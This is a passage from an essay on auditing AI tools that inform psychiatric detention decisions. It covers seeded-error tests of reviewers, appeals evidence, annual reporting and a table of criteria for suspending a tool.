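The problem distorts measurements of the software too. If a correct warning of violence leads to a detention that prevents the violence, the warning will appear in the records as a false alarm.

Comparing strict and lenient reviewers can partly fill the gap, as Emanuel and colleagues did with physicians in Allegheny County. A hospital could test the software in a similar way by showing its output only on randomly chosen shifts. This is ethical as long as staff still get urgent facts on every shift and nobody has shown that the output improves decisions.

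One hospital will rarely have enough patients for either comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 2% to 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each group. The result would also be an average, so it could show that the extra detentions did more harm than good without identifying which patients should have gone home.

Appeals provide evidence about individual cases. Each time a tribunal discharges a patient, the hospital can check whether an AI output contributed to the detention and whether the reviewer could have spotted a fault in that output. A discharge doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, because the patient may have recovered since, so the hospital has to look at what the reviewer knew at the time.

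A hospital can make many errors and still receive few appeals. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Psychiatric patients may be too ill, frightened or sedated to persist for that long. The hospital should therefore give a random sample of the cases that weren't appealed the same scrutiny as those that were. People it wrongly sent home have no detention to appeal against, so it has to look for those errors in its investigations of suicides and serious violence.

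### What to publish and when to suspend a tool

At least once a year, a hospital should publish what each tool is for, which version and cut-off it uses, and how many outputs its reviewers saw. It should give its estimates of e, c and f with confidence intervals, and state who wrote the test cases and how many there were. It should show reviewers' error rates with and without the output side by side. The report should also cover results by patient group, reviews too short to be real, tribunal discharges in cases where an output played a part, and every suspension. It can include agreement and override rates, but only alongside these other measures.

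Someone who did not choose or buy the tool should have the power to suspend it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a clinical lead who suspends a diagnostic tool for the affected conditions, tells the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. They don't set a threshold for suspension. The criteria in the table are proposals for tools that inform detention or forced medication.

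| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong output gets past the reviewer and contributes to a wrongful detention or forced dose | Suspend that use at once and trace other patients whom the fault may have affected |
| Reviewers make more errors with the output than without it | Suspend until a redesigned review does better in a new test |
| Reviewers miss too many plain errors in a seeded-error test | Suspend, fix the cause and retest with new cases |
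| Reviewers correct clearly fewer errors for one group of patients | Suspend at least for that group until the hospital can explain and close the gap |
| The vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes its records system | Pause until a repeat test shows that the earlier results still hold |
| The hospital has no estimate of c after six months of use | Suspend until it has one |

The hospital has to decide what "too many" means before it sees the results. One reasonable rule is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for c must be above 80% for plain errors. Reviewers would then have to catch at least 55 of 60 planted errors, or all 20 in a test with only 20. Under this rule, the tool fails unless there is good evidence that reviewers catch enough errors, so it is unlikely to pass a small test by luck. The 80% threshold is a judgement, and the hospital should work out what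 it means for patients. If 1% of 1,000 outputs a year contain a plain error, reviewers who catch 80% of them will miss two.

A threat to suspend a tool is credible only if staff can work without it. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Regular shifts without the tool's output would help clinicians keep their skills and would show how well they decide alone.

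A hospital that suspends a tool does not have to end every use of it. A model whose flags mislead reviewers about detention might still help staff decide which patients to offer a crisis plan. The hospital would need to test that use separately and keep the flags away from anyone deciding on detention.
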